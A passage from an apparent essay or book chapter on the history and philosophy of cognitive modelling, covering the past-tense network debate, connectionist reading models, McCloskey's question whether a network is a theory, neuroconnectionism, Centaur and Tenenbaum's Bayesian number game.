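| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| walk | 0, off (wrong) | 1, on | 2, on |
| kick | 1, on | 0, off (wrong) | 2, on |
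| help | 1, on | 1, on | 1, on |
| take | 1, on (wrong) | 0, off | 0, off |

The error on "walk" raises the shared weight to 1. This turns the unit on for "kick" and "help", but also for "take", so the network produces something like "taked". The correction lowers the shared weight to 0 and the weight from the unit for "take" to −1. An error on "kick" then raises the shared weight back to 1, but the −1 cancels it for "take", and from then on all four verbs come out right. A new verb, "rick", gets a total of 1 from the shared weight alone and becomes "ricked".

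One could fairly call that shared weight a rule, but in the full network the same tendency is spread over many weights, which also handle the exceptions. Learning an exception can also take far longer. Rumelhart and McClelland trained an eight-unit network on 17 regular patterns and one exception. After 40 sweeps, the network still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and it needed about 500 sweeps to get it right almost always.

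### What the network got right

The full network went through the same sequence as children. It did well on the first ten verbs, but its performance on the irregular ones fell when the other 410 verbs were added. For about 20 sweeps, regularised forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct ones. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland measured these strengths by comparing a few candidate forms that they supplied. Letting the network choose freely among strings of sounds throughout training would have taken more than three years of computer time.

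The network also matched some details of children's speech that Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin had reported in 1982. Preschool children tend to leave verbs that already end in t or d unchanged, and so did the network. Children regularise verbs like "blow" most often and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least. Bybee and Slobin thought that "blew" sounds so unlike "blow" that children have trouble connecting the two. But the network always received the correct pairs and still performed poorly on these verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland argued that "blew" conflicts with nearly everything else the network has learned, while "felt" and "caught" at least end in t, as many regular past tenses do. Building the model was useful because it showed that the difficulty could arise without the cause Bybee and Slobin had proposed.

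For the new verbs, Rumelhart and McClelland did let the network choose freely, and counted every response above a minimum strength. The 72 regular verbs among them came out as follows:

| Response | Number of verbs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the correct form | 48 | |
| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 | "mailed" and "membled" for "mail" |
| Only wrong forms | 6 | "slept" for "slip" |
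| No response strong enough to count | 6 | "jump" |

When tested on the 14 new irregular verbs, the network produced both "wept" and "weeped", and both "clung" and "clinged", so it had also picked up some of the smaller patterns.

Rumelhart and McClelland concluded from these results that children can learn the past tense without working out its rules, or even realising that it has any.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

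In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince analyzed the model in great detail. They admired its precision, which they called "virtually unheard of" in research on how children learn language, but concluded that the model was wrong about both adults and children.

Pinker and Prince first criticized how the network encodes words, as sets of three-sound sequences, or triples. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "albal" (straight) and "albalbal" (ramrod straight). Both break down into the same set of triples, so the network cannot tell them apart. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, although they contain the same sounds and such swaps are common in the history of languages ("bird" was once "brid"). The code also cannot represent "killed" as "kill" with a d added. It has to replace the last triple of "kill" with two new ones. Yet the network could easily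 learn to reverse every word, turning "pit" into "tip", which no language does.

"Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have different past tenses, so no network that receives only sounds can get both right, however well it encodes them. Pinker and Prince also pointed out that the choice among the sounds of -ed, as in "walked", "jogged" and "patted", has little to do with the past tense itself. The same choice appears in adjectives ("hooked", "horned", "one-handed"), and a parallel one appears in plurals and possessives. Rule theories explain this with general rules about which sounds can end an English word. A network trained only on the past tense would have to learn the pattern separately.

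Pinker and Prince objected to the account of children because of the training schedule. Regular verbs made up 20% of the network's vocabulary for the first ten sweeps and 80% after that, and performance on irregular verbs began to fall exactly when the proportion changed. Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated the transition, but thought it roughly matched the sudden growth in children's vocabularies. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of four children and found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, with no consistent rise before errors like "goed" began. Plurals are an even clearer case, since only four of the 25 most common nouns for countable objects are irregular. A child never has a vocabulary dominated by irregular plurals, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots".

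Pinker and Prince also judged the responses to new verbs more severely. They counted 20 of the 72 regular verbs, or 28%, as serious failures, but they listed "smoke" twice, so the figure should be 26%. Their count included verbs for which the network gave a bizarre form, such as "membled" or "toureder", alongside the correct one. Rumelhart and McClelland had already pointed out that Berko's young children gave the regular form of invented verbs only 51% of the time. But the network had finished its training, while those children were still learning and would grow up to form the past tense of verbs like "jump" without hesitation.

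Finally, Pinker and Prince showed that some of the network's successes did not require a network. They sketched a program that forms rules from examples and strengthens each rule with every verb that fits it. The program calculates the strength of a possible past tense by multiplying the strength of its rule by how well the verb matches that rule, and the strongest form wins. For example, "speak" might match the rule behind "spoke" at 0.75 and the regular rule at 0.2. If the irregular rule has a strength of 1 and the regular rule a strength of 2, "spoke" gets 0.75 and "speaked" gets 0.4. If the regular rule's strength then rises to 4 while the irregular rule's stays at 1, "speaked" gets 0.8 and replaces "spoke". So a system of explicit rules can also start making mistakes on verbs it used to get right.

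The evidence about children's vocabularies seems to me the most damaging part of this critique, because it counts against Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation of their main result. The "albal" example is a problem only for their code, which they never claimed would work for every language.

### Properties to explore

Pinker and Prince had listed the network's code and its direct route from the sound of a verb to the sound of its past tense among the model's "fundamental linguistic assumptions". McClelland objected to this description in 2009. He wrote that he and Rumelhart had chosen those properties to explore what followed from them, and that in 1986 they had claimed only that the code was good enough for the 500 most common English verbs. He agreed that critics should point out a model's deficiencies, and admitted that he and Rumelhart had paid less attention to their own model's failures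 than to its successes.

The reply is fair about the code, but the model can still be refuted. Whatever the properties are called, a network that has them produces "membled", which English speakers do not. The training schedule is harder for McClelland to defend. If it was only something to explore, the simulations showed that a sudden influx of regular verbs would produce the dip, but not whether that is why children say "goed". That is a much weaker conclusion than the one he and Rumelhart drew in 1986.

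The reply does protect the broader idea that connections and distributed representations can replace linguistic rules, since one failed network cannot refute it. But modellers must then judge successes by the same standard, rather than crediting the broad idea when a network works and blaming the details when it doesn't. McClelland pointed to later modellers who had kept the essential properties and changed the rest. MacWhinney and Leinbach in 1991, and Joanisse and Seidenberg in 1999, improved the representation of words and added information about meaning, which lets a network distinguish "ring" from "wring".

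### Thirty years of repairs

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, returned to the problem with an encoder-decoder, a design from machine translation. One recurrent network reads the verb sound by sound, and another produces the past tense sound by sound, using attention to refer to the input. Triples are unnecessary because the first network reads the sounds in order. The model had no built-in information about which sounds are similar, so it had to learn that too. It learned both regular and irregular verbs almost perfectly, and when trained on several kinds of verb ending at once, it could apply sound patterns from one to another. These results answer much of the 1988 critique. However, Kirov and Cotterell could not tell whether the model handled regular and irregular verbs in separate ways, because its internal computations remained opaque.

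Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network inflected invented verbs much as people do. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, tested this by training 20 networks of the same design, ten on each of two lists of about 4,000 verbs. The networks got more than 99% of these verbs right on average. Corkery and her colleagues then compared the networks' responses to invented verbs with those that Albright and Hayes had collected from people in 2003. The correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular forms, depending on the random starting weights. Kirov and Cotterell had trained only one network, and its results were at the high end.

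Corkery and colleagues trained 50 networks and pooled their answers, because each network might be better treated as one person than as an average speaker. Like people, the pooled networks gave more irregular forms for invented verbs that resemble many real irregular ones. But they matched people poorly on individual verbs, and worse than Albright and Hayes's model, which uses explicit rules. One of its rules changes the vowel of verbs like "read" and "breed", so it can turn the invented verb "gleed" into "gled", while a competing rule gives "gleeded". Each rule has a confidence score based on how many verbs it could apply to and how often it works.

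This result also complicates a later defence of networks. McClelland and Patterson argued that a rule should appear suddenly and apply to every verb regardless of its sound or meaning, whereas networks, like people, learn gradually and are sensitive to both. That is good evidence against a single all-or-nothing rule. But Albright and Hayes's rules vary in strength and depend on the verb's sound, so the evidence about sound does not count against them, and the two sides now differ less than they did in 1986.

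Researchers now ask similar questions about networks that were not built to model the past tense. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) examined networks trained on recorded speech, using analogies such as "daughter" is to "daughters" as "own" is to "owns". The networks' representations were relatively insensitive to whether an ending marked a plural noun or a verb. Pinker and Prince had complained that separate networks would miss what these endings have in common. A network trained on speech in general seems to pick up the shared sound pattern, but it may lose the grammatical distinction in doing so.

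Large language models have also been given wug tests. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) bases the finding in its title on tests with 30 invented words in each of several languages. Larger communities probably produce more training text, and if so, the models' accuracy with word endings depends heavily on the amount of text. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) adapted an experiment that controls the proportion of regular words, which the 1986 schedule had left open to dispute. Learners see nine invented nouns, some of which take the regular plural ending -ka, and then form plurals of new ones. In the original experiments, children tended to apply the ending all or none of the time, while adults varied their use of it.

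Researchers can also run a wug test inside a network. According to *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), language models encode the sound information needed to choose between "a" and "an" along a single direction in the space of numbers that represents their vocabulary. The models may not use this information, because they could have memorised which article goes with each familiar word. To test this, the study creates artificial vocabulary items that differ only along that direction. If the choice of article changes with them, memorised pairs cannot explain it. Rumelhart and McClelland had no comparable test of which information their network used.

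### Reading aloud

A similar dispute arose over reading. English readers can pronounce exceptions such as "pint" and unfamiliar nonwords such as "mave". Many psychologists thought this required two routes, one that looks up known words and another that applies rules. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and McClelland described a network that used a single route for all words. McClelland recounts that it read both regular words and exceptions correctly and fitted data from a wide range of experiments.

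In 1990 Besner and colleagues tested Seidenberg and McClelland's reading network on nonwords. For some sets of nonwords, people followed the pronunciation rules about 95% of the time, but the network did so only about 60% of the time. Supporters of the two-route theory concluded that no single procedure could read both exceptions and nonwords. Seidenberg and McClelland suspected that the problem was how their network represented words. Like the past-tense network, it relied largely on triples, so what it learned about a letter in one setting did not carry over well to others.

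In 1996 Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Patterson trained a very similar network with a better code, in which units stood for letters and sounds before, in or after the vowel. It read exceptions and nonwords about as well as people do, and still reproduced the other findings the 1989 network had explained. This refuted the claim that a single route could not read both kinds of word, but it did not establish that people have only one route, because, as McClelland himself stressed, a good fit cannot show that a model works the way people do.

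### Which part is to blame?

When a network fails, the fault may lie in its architecture, code, learning rule, training examples or error measure, or in how the modeller reads its answers. The failure alone doesn't show which. Critics tend to blame the central idea and modellers a detail, and the same failure is usually consistent with both explanations. This is one reason Michael McCloskey and others doubted that such networks could serve as theories.

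One can settle such a question, as with the reading models, by changing the suspected part, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and seeing whether the failure disappears. But between 1986 and 2018, modellers of the past tense changed the code, the architecture, the training method and the list of verbs, so we cannot tell from the encoder-decoder's success which change mattered most. Some narrower tests were easy to describe. Pinker and Prince, for example, wondered what would have happened if the network had seen its first ten verbs 190 times instead of ten before the others were added. If the irregular forms had then survived, the dip would have depended on a detail of the training schedule.

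The same problem arises when a network succeeds. Pinker and Prince complained that Rumelhart and McClelland had compared their network's overall output with children's speech without working out which of its properties were responsible for the match. Pinker and Prince's own rule program helped to address this by showing that competition between patterns of different strengths could produce the errors without a network. Corkery and colleagues' repeated training runs also helped, because a correlation that changes greatly with the starting weights is weak evidence that the network's design deserves the credit.

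If the code was to blame in 1989, the critics may still have been partly right, because repairing it required knowledge about the task, specifically how the parts of a word contribute to its pronunciation. Pinker and Prince had predicted that better networks would owe their main structures to higher-level theories of this kind, and cited Marr on the need for them. The encoder-decoder is a partial exception because it learned which sounds are alike, but its designers still built in the fact that words are sequences.

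Seidenberg took part in this debate for decades. Looking back after 25 years, he and Plaut found it unclear who had won. But they thought the model's core ideas had spread to many areas of language research and had shifted attention from abstract descriptions of grammar to the statistics of the language people hear.

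## Is a network that fits the data a theory?

The psychologist Michael McCloskey denied that Seidenberg and McClelland's 1989 network explained reading, even though it read words aloud much as people do. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), he argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they can help researchers develop theories.

### McCloskey's argument

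The argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. A theory of an ability has to say which features of the mind produce it, and why those features have that effect.
2. A trained network reproduces the ability, but running it doesn't reveal which of its features matter or why.
3. So the network is not a theory.
4. It doesn't simulate a theory either. A program can simulate a theory only if somebody has stated the theory, and nobody stated the procedure that training produced.

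Publishing every weight would not make the network a theory, because a complete description would also include the number of hidden units, the size of the training steps and many other choices the modeller made for convenience, without distinguishing them from the features that produce the behaviour.

McCloskey thought networks could still be useful the way animal models are. A rat's kidney is not a theory of the human kidney, but physiologists can experiment on it and may arrive at a theory that covers both. Churchland and Sejnowski had much the same idea when they called NETtalk a "preparation".

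One of McCloskey's own experiments shows how this can work. In 1989 he and Neal Cohen reported that a network trained by back-propagation on one set of material, and then only on another, loses much of the first set, an effect called catastrophic interference. It can occur even with a single output unit. Suppose item A turns on a shared input and an input of its own, and the output should be 1. Training from zero raises both weights to 0.5. Item B turns on the shared input and a different one of its own, and the output should be −1. Training on B alone lowers the shared weight to −0.25 and sets B's own weight to −0.75. The output for A has now dropped from 1 to 0.25. If A and B alternate during training, the shared weight ends up at 0, the items' own weights end up at 1 and −1, and both outputs are correct.

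People don't forget so drastically. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly used this apparent refutation in 1995 to explain why the brain might need two memory systems, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and the cortex learning slowly from many interleaved examples. Plaut and McClelland later defended networks on the grounds that a successful one shows that a set of principles is sufficient for a task, and a failed one gives researchers a chance to find out how the principles need to change. This is close to McCloskey's view, since the theory here is the account of two memory systems, which people worked out after seeing a network fail.

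### Seidenberg's reply

Mark Seidenberg answered McCloskey in 1993 by borrowing Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory summarises the findings about one task and predicts new ones. An explanatory theory derives the findings from what Seidenberg called "a small set of concepts that are independently motivated". For connectionists, these concepts are general principles about learning and representation, together with facts about the task, such as the spelling of English.

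The reading network gave him an example. People are slower to read exceptions such as "pint" than regular words, but the difference is small for very common words. A descriptive theory can simply record this. Seidenberg's approach derives it from two general facts about networks: every training word changes weights that similar words share, and a unit's output levels off as its input grows. With made-up numbers, let a common word contribute 3 to its own total and a rare word 1, and let similar words add 1 to a regular word and subtract 1 from an exception. The logistic function then gives these outputs:

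| | Regular word | Exception | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Rare | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

One can follow this explanation without knowing what any particular hidden unit does. It also applies beyond reading, to any task where a network learns many regular cases and a few exceptions.

I think this answers McCloskey's conclusion about connectionism well, but not his conclusion about networks. The two principles explain the finding, and one can state them without the network. The network was needed to check that they still have this effect when thousands of words compete for the same weights. This fits McClelland's view of models as tools for finding out what an idea implies.

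### What does unit 123 stand for?

The psychologist Christopher Green reopened the dispute in 1998 with *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, which started from what theoretical terms do in other sciences. Mendel never saw a gene, but each gene in his theory accounted for a particular trait. Atkinson and Shiffrin's model of memory has a short-term store and a long-term store, and psychologists designed experiments to block one and measure the other. If someone asks why a program for parsing sentences contains a rule called ATTACH-NOUN, the programmer can answer that the program needs it to attach nouns to noun phrases. But if someone asks why a network contains unit 123, there is probably no particular reason to give.

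A successful network with 326 units does not confirm that the mind uses 326 of anything, since 325 or 350 might have worked as well. A modeller can reply that only the general design is being tested. Green thought this claim too weak to be worth much, because giving up the details of a theory protects it from refutation.

Green asked readers to imagine a historian who trains a network on the economic and political conditions before past uprisings. The network learns to predict which uprisings became revolutions, using 72 hidden units that together form "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation". The historian has a working simulation but has learned very little about revolutions. Green also suspected that networks often succeed where symbolic models fail because they have many more adjustable quantities.

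In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, Green (2001) described a network of this kind that he had built himself, called LOGINET2. It learned to rewrite logical formulas, for example turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q". After training on 80% of the standard transformations, it got the other 20% right. In Newell and Simon's early logic program, a specific step replaces the "if" with an "or". Green could find no such step in LOGINET2, where the same weights carried out every transformation.

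The only solution he saw was to treat units as neurons. Individual neurons don't stand for beliefs or concepts either, so nobody would expect the units to. But modellers would then have to limit themselves to what is known about neurons, and most were unwilling.

Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, replied that Green was looking for the theory in the wrong place. In his view, scientists propose theories, and models help to develop and test them. The end product is an article that states the modeller's ideas and the reasons for them. Its theoretical terms refer to properties of whole networks rather than to units and weights, and these properties would be worth studying even if the architecture were completely artificial. Goldsmith placed such theories at Marr's algorithmic level. He called it "unfortunate" that some connectionists claimed to have dissolved the distinction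 between software and hardware, and added that an important part of their work, including the 1995 theory of two memory systems, was at Marr's computational level.

This requires the explanation to come from the modeller rather than the network, which seems right, but it also means that a modeller who can't state any such properties has no theory. Forster made this demand explicit in *Computational Modeling and Elementary Process Analysis in Visual Word Recognition*, writing that "a simulation is not equivalent to an explanation" and that a detailed account of how the network performs the task has to accompany the simulation.

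Max Coltheart, who had long defended the two-route theory of reading, doubted that modellers could meet the demand. In *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, he distinguished a network's layout, which the modeller chooses, from its functional architecture, which is how it divides up the work. Psychologists want to know people's functional architecture. Back-propagation produces the functional architecture of a trained network, so modellers have to discover it, and Plaut and McClelland did have to analyse their single-route network to check that it had not developed two routes. Their answer may also have depended on the arbitrary choice of 100 hidden units. With about 700 exceptions to learn, the network could not have given each exception its own unit, even if people's minds do something similar.

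Coltheart concluded that the psychologist should specify the functional architecture first and then wire a network to match it. He valued such models highly because they show that a theory can work at all, and because writing the program exposes gaps that the theorist had not noticed. Specifying the architecture first applies Marr's order of work one level down, between the procedure and the network. It avoids the problem of interpretation, but a hand-wired model can still fit the data when people use a different procedure, because several procedures can produce the same behaviour.

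### Reading "cat" as "dog"

Deep dyslexia is a good test of these arguments, because modellers built a network to explain it and then investigated which of the network's features mattered. People with this disorder, which follows brain damage, make both errors of meaning, such as reading "cat" as "dog", and visual errors, such as reading "cat" as "cot". The two kinds of error might seem to come from damage to two separate parts of the reading system.

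In 1991 Hinton and Shallice trained a network to go from a word's letters to its meaning and then damaged it. The damaged network made both kinds of error, confusing words that look alike and words with related meanings. Each word's meaning is an attractor, a stable pattern that the network settles into from any starting pattern close enough to it. Suppose, to simplify, that meanings lie along a line, with "dog" at 0, "cat" at 4 and "cot" at 10, and that the network settles on whichever is nearest. Because "cat" and "cot" look alike, the letters c-a-t first produce a pattern slightly too close to "cot", say at 5. The healthy network still settles on "cat", but it settles on "cot" if damage shifts the starting pattern up by 3, and on "dog" if damage shifts it down by 4. So damage in one place can cause both kinds of error.

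The 1991 network by itself was open to McCloskey's objection, because its errors could have come from attractors, or from the number of units, the training procedure or the way Hinton and Shallice scored the answers. Plaut and Shallice therefore varied all of these in 1993. They found that the pattern of errors hardly depended on such details, but did depend on the network having learned attractors for word meanings. They identified four relevant properties: distributed codes for both spelling and meaning, learning by small reductions in error, attractors, and richer meanings for concrete words than for abstract ones.

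This supports Goldsmith against Green. Attractors had a particular function even though unit 123 did not, and the theory can be refuted, because a network without attractors should not produce the same errors. It also supports McCloskey, because the explanation came from comparing many networks, two years after the first one had fitted the data.

Plaut and Shallice's account meets Seidenberg's standard only in part. Attractors are independently motivated, since modellers had already used them to explain how people recall a whole memory from a fragment. The assumption that concrete words have richer meanings is more doubtful. People with deep dyslexia read concrete words better than abstract ones, and Plaut and Shallice built a difference in richness into the network's code for meaning. Without separate evidence for that difference, this part of the account is closer to a description than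 an explanation. Coltheart could still object that Plaut and Shallice had varied only networks of one general kind, so people might make the same errors for some other reason.

### A microprocessor as a test animal

Everyone in this dispute agreed that somebody has to analyse the network. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested common methods of analysis by applying them to a machine that engineers already understand completely.

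The machine was the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped all the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they could record or disable any transistor in the simulation.

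They also knew what a good explanation would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the unit that adds two stored numbers. That unit consists of adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. None of the methods recovered this organisation:

| Method | Result | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
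| Sort the transistors by their connections | Several "types" | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors were necessary for just one game | They do general jobs, such as adding |
| Measure what each transistor responds to | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn | None was directly related to that brightness |
| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms much like those of a brain | They are by-products of the computation |
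| Test whether activity in one area predicts later activity in another | Some correct links between areas | It also missed real ones |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Some patterns followed the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | This reveals little about how it processes information |

The result for disabled transistors is the easiest to misread. If only Donkey Kong uses an adder while starting up, damage to the adder stops only that game. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might then conclude that the damaged transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

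Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains differ from processors in many ways, and that they had observed only a narrow range of behaviour. It would have helped to control which instructions the chip was running in order to isolate one computation, as modellers can already do with a trained network. It would also have helped to use methods that look for parts within parts and, "most obviously", to have better theories, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. This suggestion about theories is close to Marr's advice.

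The study also shows the difference between prediction and explanation more clearly than any network does. The transistor-level simulator predicts the voltage on every wire, but a person could run it for years without learning that the chip adds numbers. Fitting the data perfectly is therefore not enough to make the simulator a theory of the processor.

### Scoring networks on brain data

Since about 2014, many researchers have judged networks by how well they predict recordings from the brain. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, describe the usual method. Researchers show the same photographs to an animal and to a network that has learned to classify objects. They then predict each neuron's response from the activities u of the network's units:

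predicted response = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Researchers choose the weights w to fit the responses to some of the photographs and test the predictions on others. Another method compares the brain and the network without matching units to neurons. For every pair of photographs, it measures how differently the brain responds to the two and how differently the network does, and then compares the two sets of differences. Public rankings such as Brain-Score combine many measurements of this sort.

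In 2014, the networks that were best at classifying photographs were also the best at predicting activity in the visual cortex, although nobody had designed them for that. This encouraged what Doerig and colleagues call "computational opportunism", in which researchers took the latest engineering network and scored it against brain data without a well-formed hypothesis. In newer networks, better classification no longer brings better predictions of firing rates. Agreement has been falling when the score also requires early layers to match early visual areas and later layers to match later ones. Doerig and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists need to develop their own models and measures.

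In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues objected to the scores used to judge deep networks, because a good score does not show what a network's predictions depend on. Deep networks have a reputation as the best models of human vision because they classify photographs accurately and predict people's errors and brain activity. Suppose a neuron responds to the shape of a cat, while the network relies on the texture of fur. Shape and fur nearly always appear together in ordinary photographs, so the network might predict the neuron's response correctly 95% of the time. In an experiment that pairs cat shapes with fur half the time and with another texture the other half, it would do no better than chance. Bowers and colleagues propose building models that explain experiments like this one, in which researchers vary one thing to test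 a hypothesis, instead of competing to make the best predictions.

*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and a deep network learned to classify figures made of several parts. The network seemed to do as well as people. The experimenters then kept the parts but swapped the relation between them, so that what had been above was now below. People changed their classification, but the network did not. It had learned which parts were present, which was enough to classify the training examples correctly. The critics who report this case blame the rarity of such tests partly on peer review, which they think rewards studies that emphasise similarities between networks and people.

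Doerig and colleagues accept most of these failures but draw a different conclusion. They rely on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that a research programme has a core of assumptions surrounded by a belt of more specific hypotheses, which researchers revise first when predictions fail. When planets strayed from the paths that Newton's laws predicted, for example, astronomers looked for an unseen planet before they considered giving up the laws. The core of "neuroconnectionism" is that artificial networks are the best way to understand the brain's computations. Any particular network belongs to the belt, so its failures are "signposts, not roadblocks". For example, networks in which activity flows only forwards did not match the later part of the brain's response to an image, but networks with loops did better. Critics also objected that children don't learn from millions of labelled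 pictures, and researchers then found that networks trained without labels match the brain about as well.

Green had anticipated this defence in 1998. He mentioned Lakatos's view that new programmes need a grace period, but thought it had little merit for networks because nobody could say what their units were. His earlier complaint also applies, since a core that no experiment tests directly cannot be refuted. Lakatos's answer was that a programme must keep producing new predictions, and some of them must turn out to be true.

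By that standard, neuroconnectionism has had some successes. Bao and colleagues took the late layers of a network that classified objects and reduced their activity to a few dimensions. Cells in a high-level visual area of the monkey brain responded along the same dimensions, including cells in a region where nobody had found any clear preference. Other researchers have used networks to design images that make chosen neurons fire more than any natural picture does. These experiments change the input on purpose, which is partly what Bowers and colleagues asked for, but researchers can design a very effective image without knowing why it works.

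A better answer to Green's worry about adjustable quantities is that the experimenter sets only a network's design and training procedure. These involve far fewer choices than the network has weights, which may number in the millions, and the experimenter tests the trained network on new images.

Other psychologists disputed how bad the failures were. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) argued that deep networks let researchers study human representations as a whole without losing sight of psychology's individual findings. But *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) reports that networks' strategies have diverged further from people's as networks have become larger and more accurate. If that is right, further gains in size and accuracy will not produce better models of vision. The paper proposes changing how networks learn instead.

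### Centaur

The same question arises for language models trained to predict human choices. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and their colleagues published Centaur in *Nature*. They took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training better than the original Llama model did. In nearly every experiment it also beat the models that psychologists had developed for that task. It still predicted well when the experimenters changed the story around a task, and the extra training made its internal activity a better predictor of brain scans.

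Jeffrey Bowers, again among the critics, reported that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. A model can evidently predict people's choices in many experiments without sharing one of the best-known limits on how they think. The training data can't settle whether the model reaches its choices the way people do, because several different procedures would predict most of the choices in them.

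Binz and colleagues also used Centaur in a way that McCloskey might have approved of. In one experiment, people chose between two products on the basis of expert ratings. A second language model produced a verbal description of a strategy that people might be following, which the researchers turned into a simple formula. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but the formula did not. They used these cases to revise the formula, which then predicted the choices about as well as Centaur. Centaur showed how much of the data the first formula left unexplained, but the theory is the revised formula, which anyone can read and test.

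### Beyond prediction

Almost nobody on either side thinks that a good fit is an explanation by itself, but they differ on what else a network needs. McCloskey and Forster want an account of which features of the network produce the behaviour and how. Coltheart wants the theorist to specify a division of labour in advance and test it against rival proposals. Green would accept either units that each have an identifiable role or units that really are neurons. Bowers and colleagues require a model to correctly predict the results when an experimenter changes only the feature that a hypothesis is about.

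Seidenberg and Goldsmith would accept a few general principles from which many findings follow, whatever the individual units do. *The New Associationism* (2026) takes this approach to today's AI, looking for lessons in the general structure of its learning without addressing whether the brain contains anything like a transformer.

Doerig and colleagues also explain by principles, specifically a network's architecture, training data, objective and learning rule. They explain a brain area by finding the combination of these that produces similar responses in a network. If cells that prefer faces appear when a network learns to recognise individuals, and disappear when it learns something else, then the need to recognise individuals may be why the brain has such cells. That is an answer to Marr's question about what a system computes and why, but it would leave open which features of a face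 the cells respond to and how they combine them. Bowers and colleagues are asking about these details, which Marr would have put at the algorithmic level.

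## The Bayesian return to the computational level

While connectionists were training networks, other modellers returned to Marr's order of work. They start from a problem people have to solve, use probability theory to work out the ideal solution, and compare it with what people do. They turn later to how a mind or brain might carry out the solution. The ideal solution usually relies on Bayes' rule, a theorem about how to revise beliefs given evidence, so psychologists call such models Bayesian models of cognition.

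An earlier attempt to explain human reasoning with Bayes' rule had failed. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, experimenters in the 1960s found that people revise their beliefs roughly as the rule requires, but too slowly. In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people can be led to concentrate on the evidence in front of them and neglect how common things are in general. These results discouraged Bayesian work until 1987, when Roger Shepard used Bayes' rule to work out how any intelligent creature should generalise from one object to another, rather than asking people to estimate probabilities. John Anderson's rational analysis extended this approach to memory, categories and causes.

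### Guessing a rule from four numbers

Bayes' rule is

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / [sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over all hypotheses h′]

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. P(h), the prior, is how strongly the learner believes h beforehand. P(d | h), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if h were true. P(h | d), the posterior, is how strongly the learner should believe h after seeing the data. The sum in the denominator only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

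Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, applied Bayes' rule to a guessing game. Eight people imagined a computer program that accepts some numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. They saw one or more numbers that the program accepted, and rated how likely it was to accept each of 30 others. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the other powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, although "even numbers" fits those examples equally well. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they rated nearby numbers highly, with ratings falling below 0.5 about two or three places beyond the examples.

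Tenenbaum's model assumes that the examples are drawn at random from the numbers the program accepts. If it accepts n numbers, each has a 1/n chance of being drawn, so k examples have a likelihood of 1/nᵏ. Every example that fits both a small set and a large one therefore makes the small set more probable relative to the large one. Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version of the model, illustrates this with the six powers of two and the 50 even numbers up to 100. The table adds a third hypothesis and gives all three the same prior.

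| Hypothesis | Numbers in the set | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.60 | 0.9998 |
| Numbers from 10 to 20 | 11 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.07 | 0.0002 |

The probability that the program will accept a new number is the sum of the posteriors of the hypotheses that include it. After 16 alone, this is 0.67 for 32, 0.33 for 17 and 0.07 for 50. After all four examples, it is 1 for 32 and practically 0 for the other two. The same calculation therefore looks like a judgement of similarity when several hypotheses remain plausible, and like a rule once a single hypothesis has nearly all the probability. Many psychologists had assumed that people have a separate mechanism for each.

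The full model had 5,083 hypotheses, including squares, primes, multiples of small numbers and every range of consecutive numbers. It accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version that ignored the size of the sets and 47% for one that used only the smallest set that fitted. Tenenbaum obtained similar results with made-up words. People who saw one toy animal called a "blicket" extended the word in a graded way, but after seeing three Dalmatians they mostly restricted it to Dalmatians.

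### Claims about the task, and what they leave open

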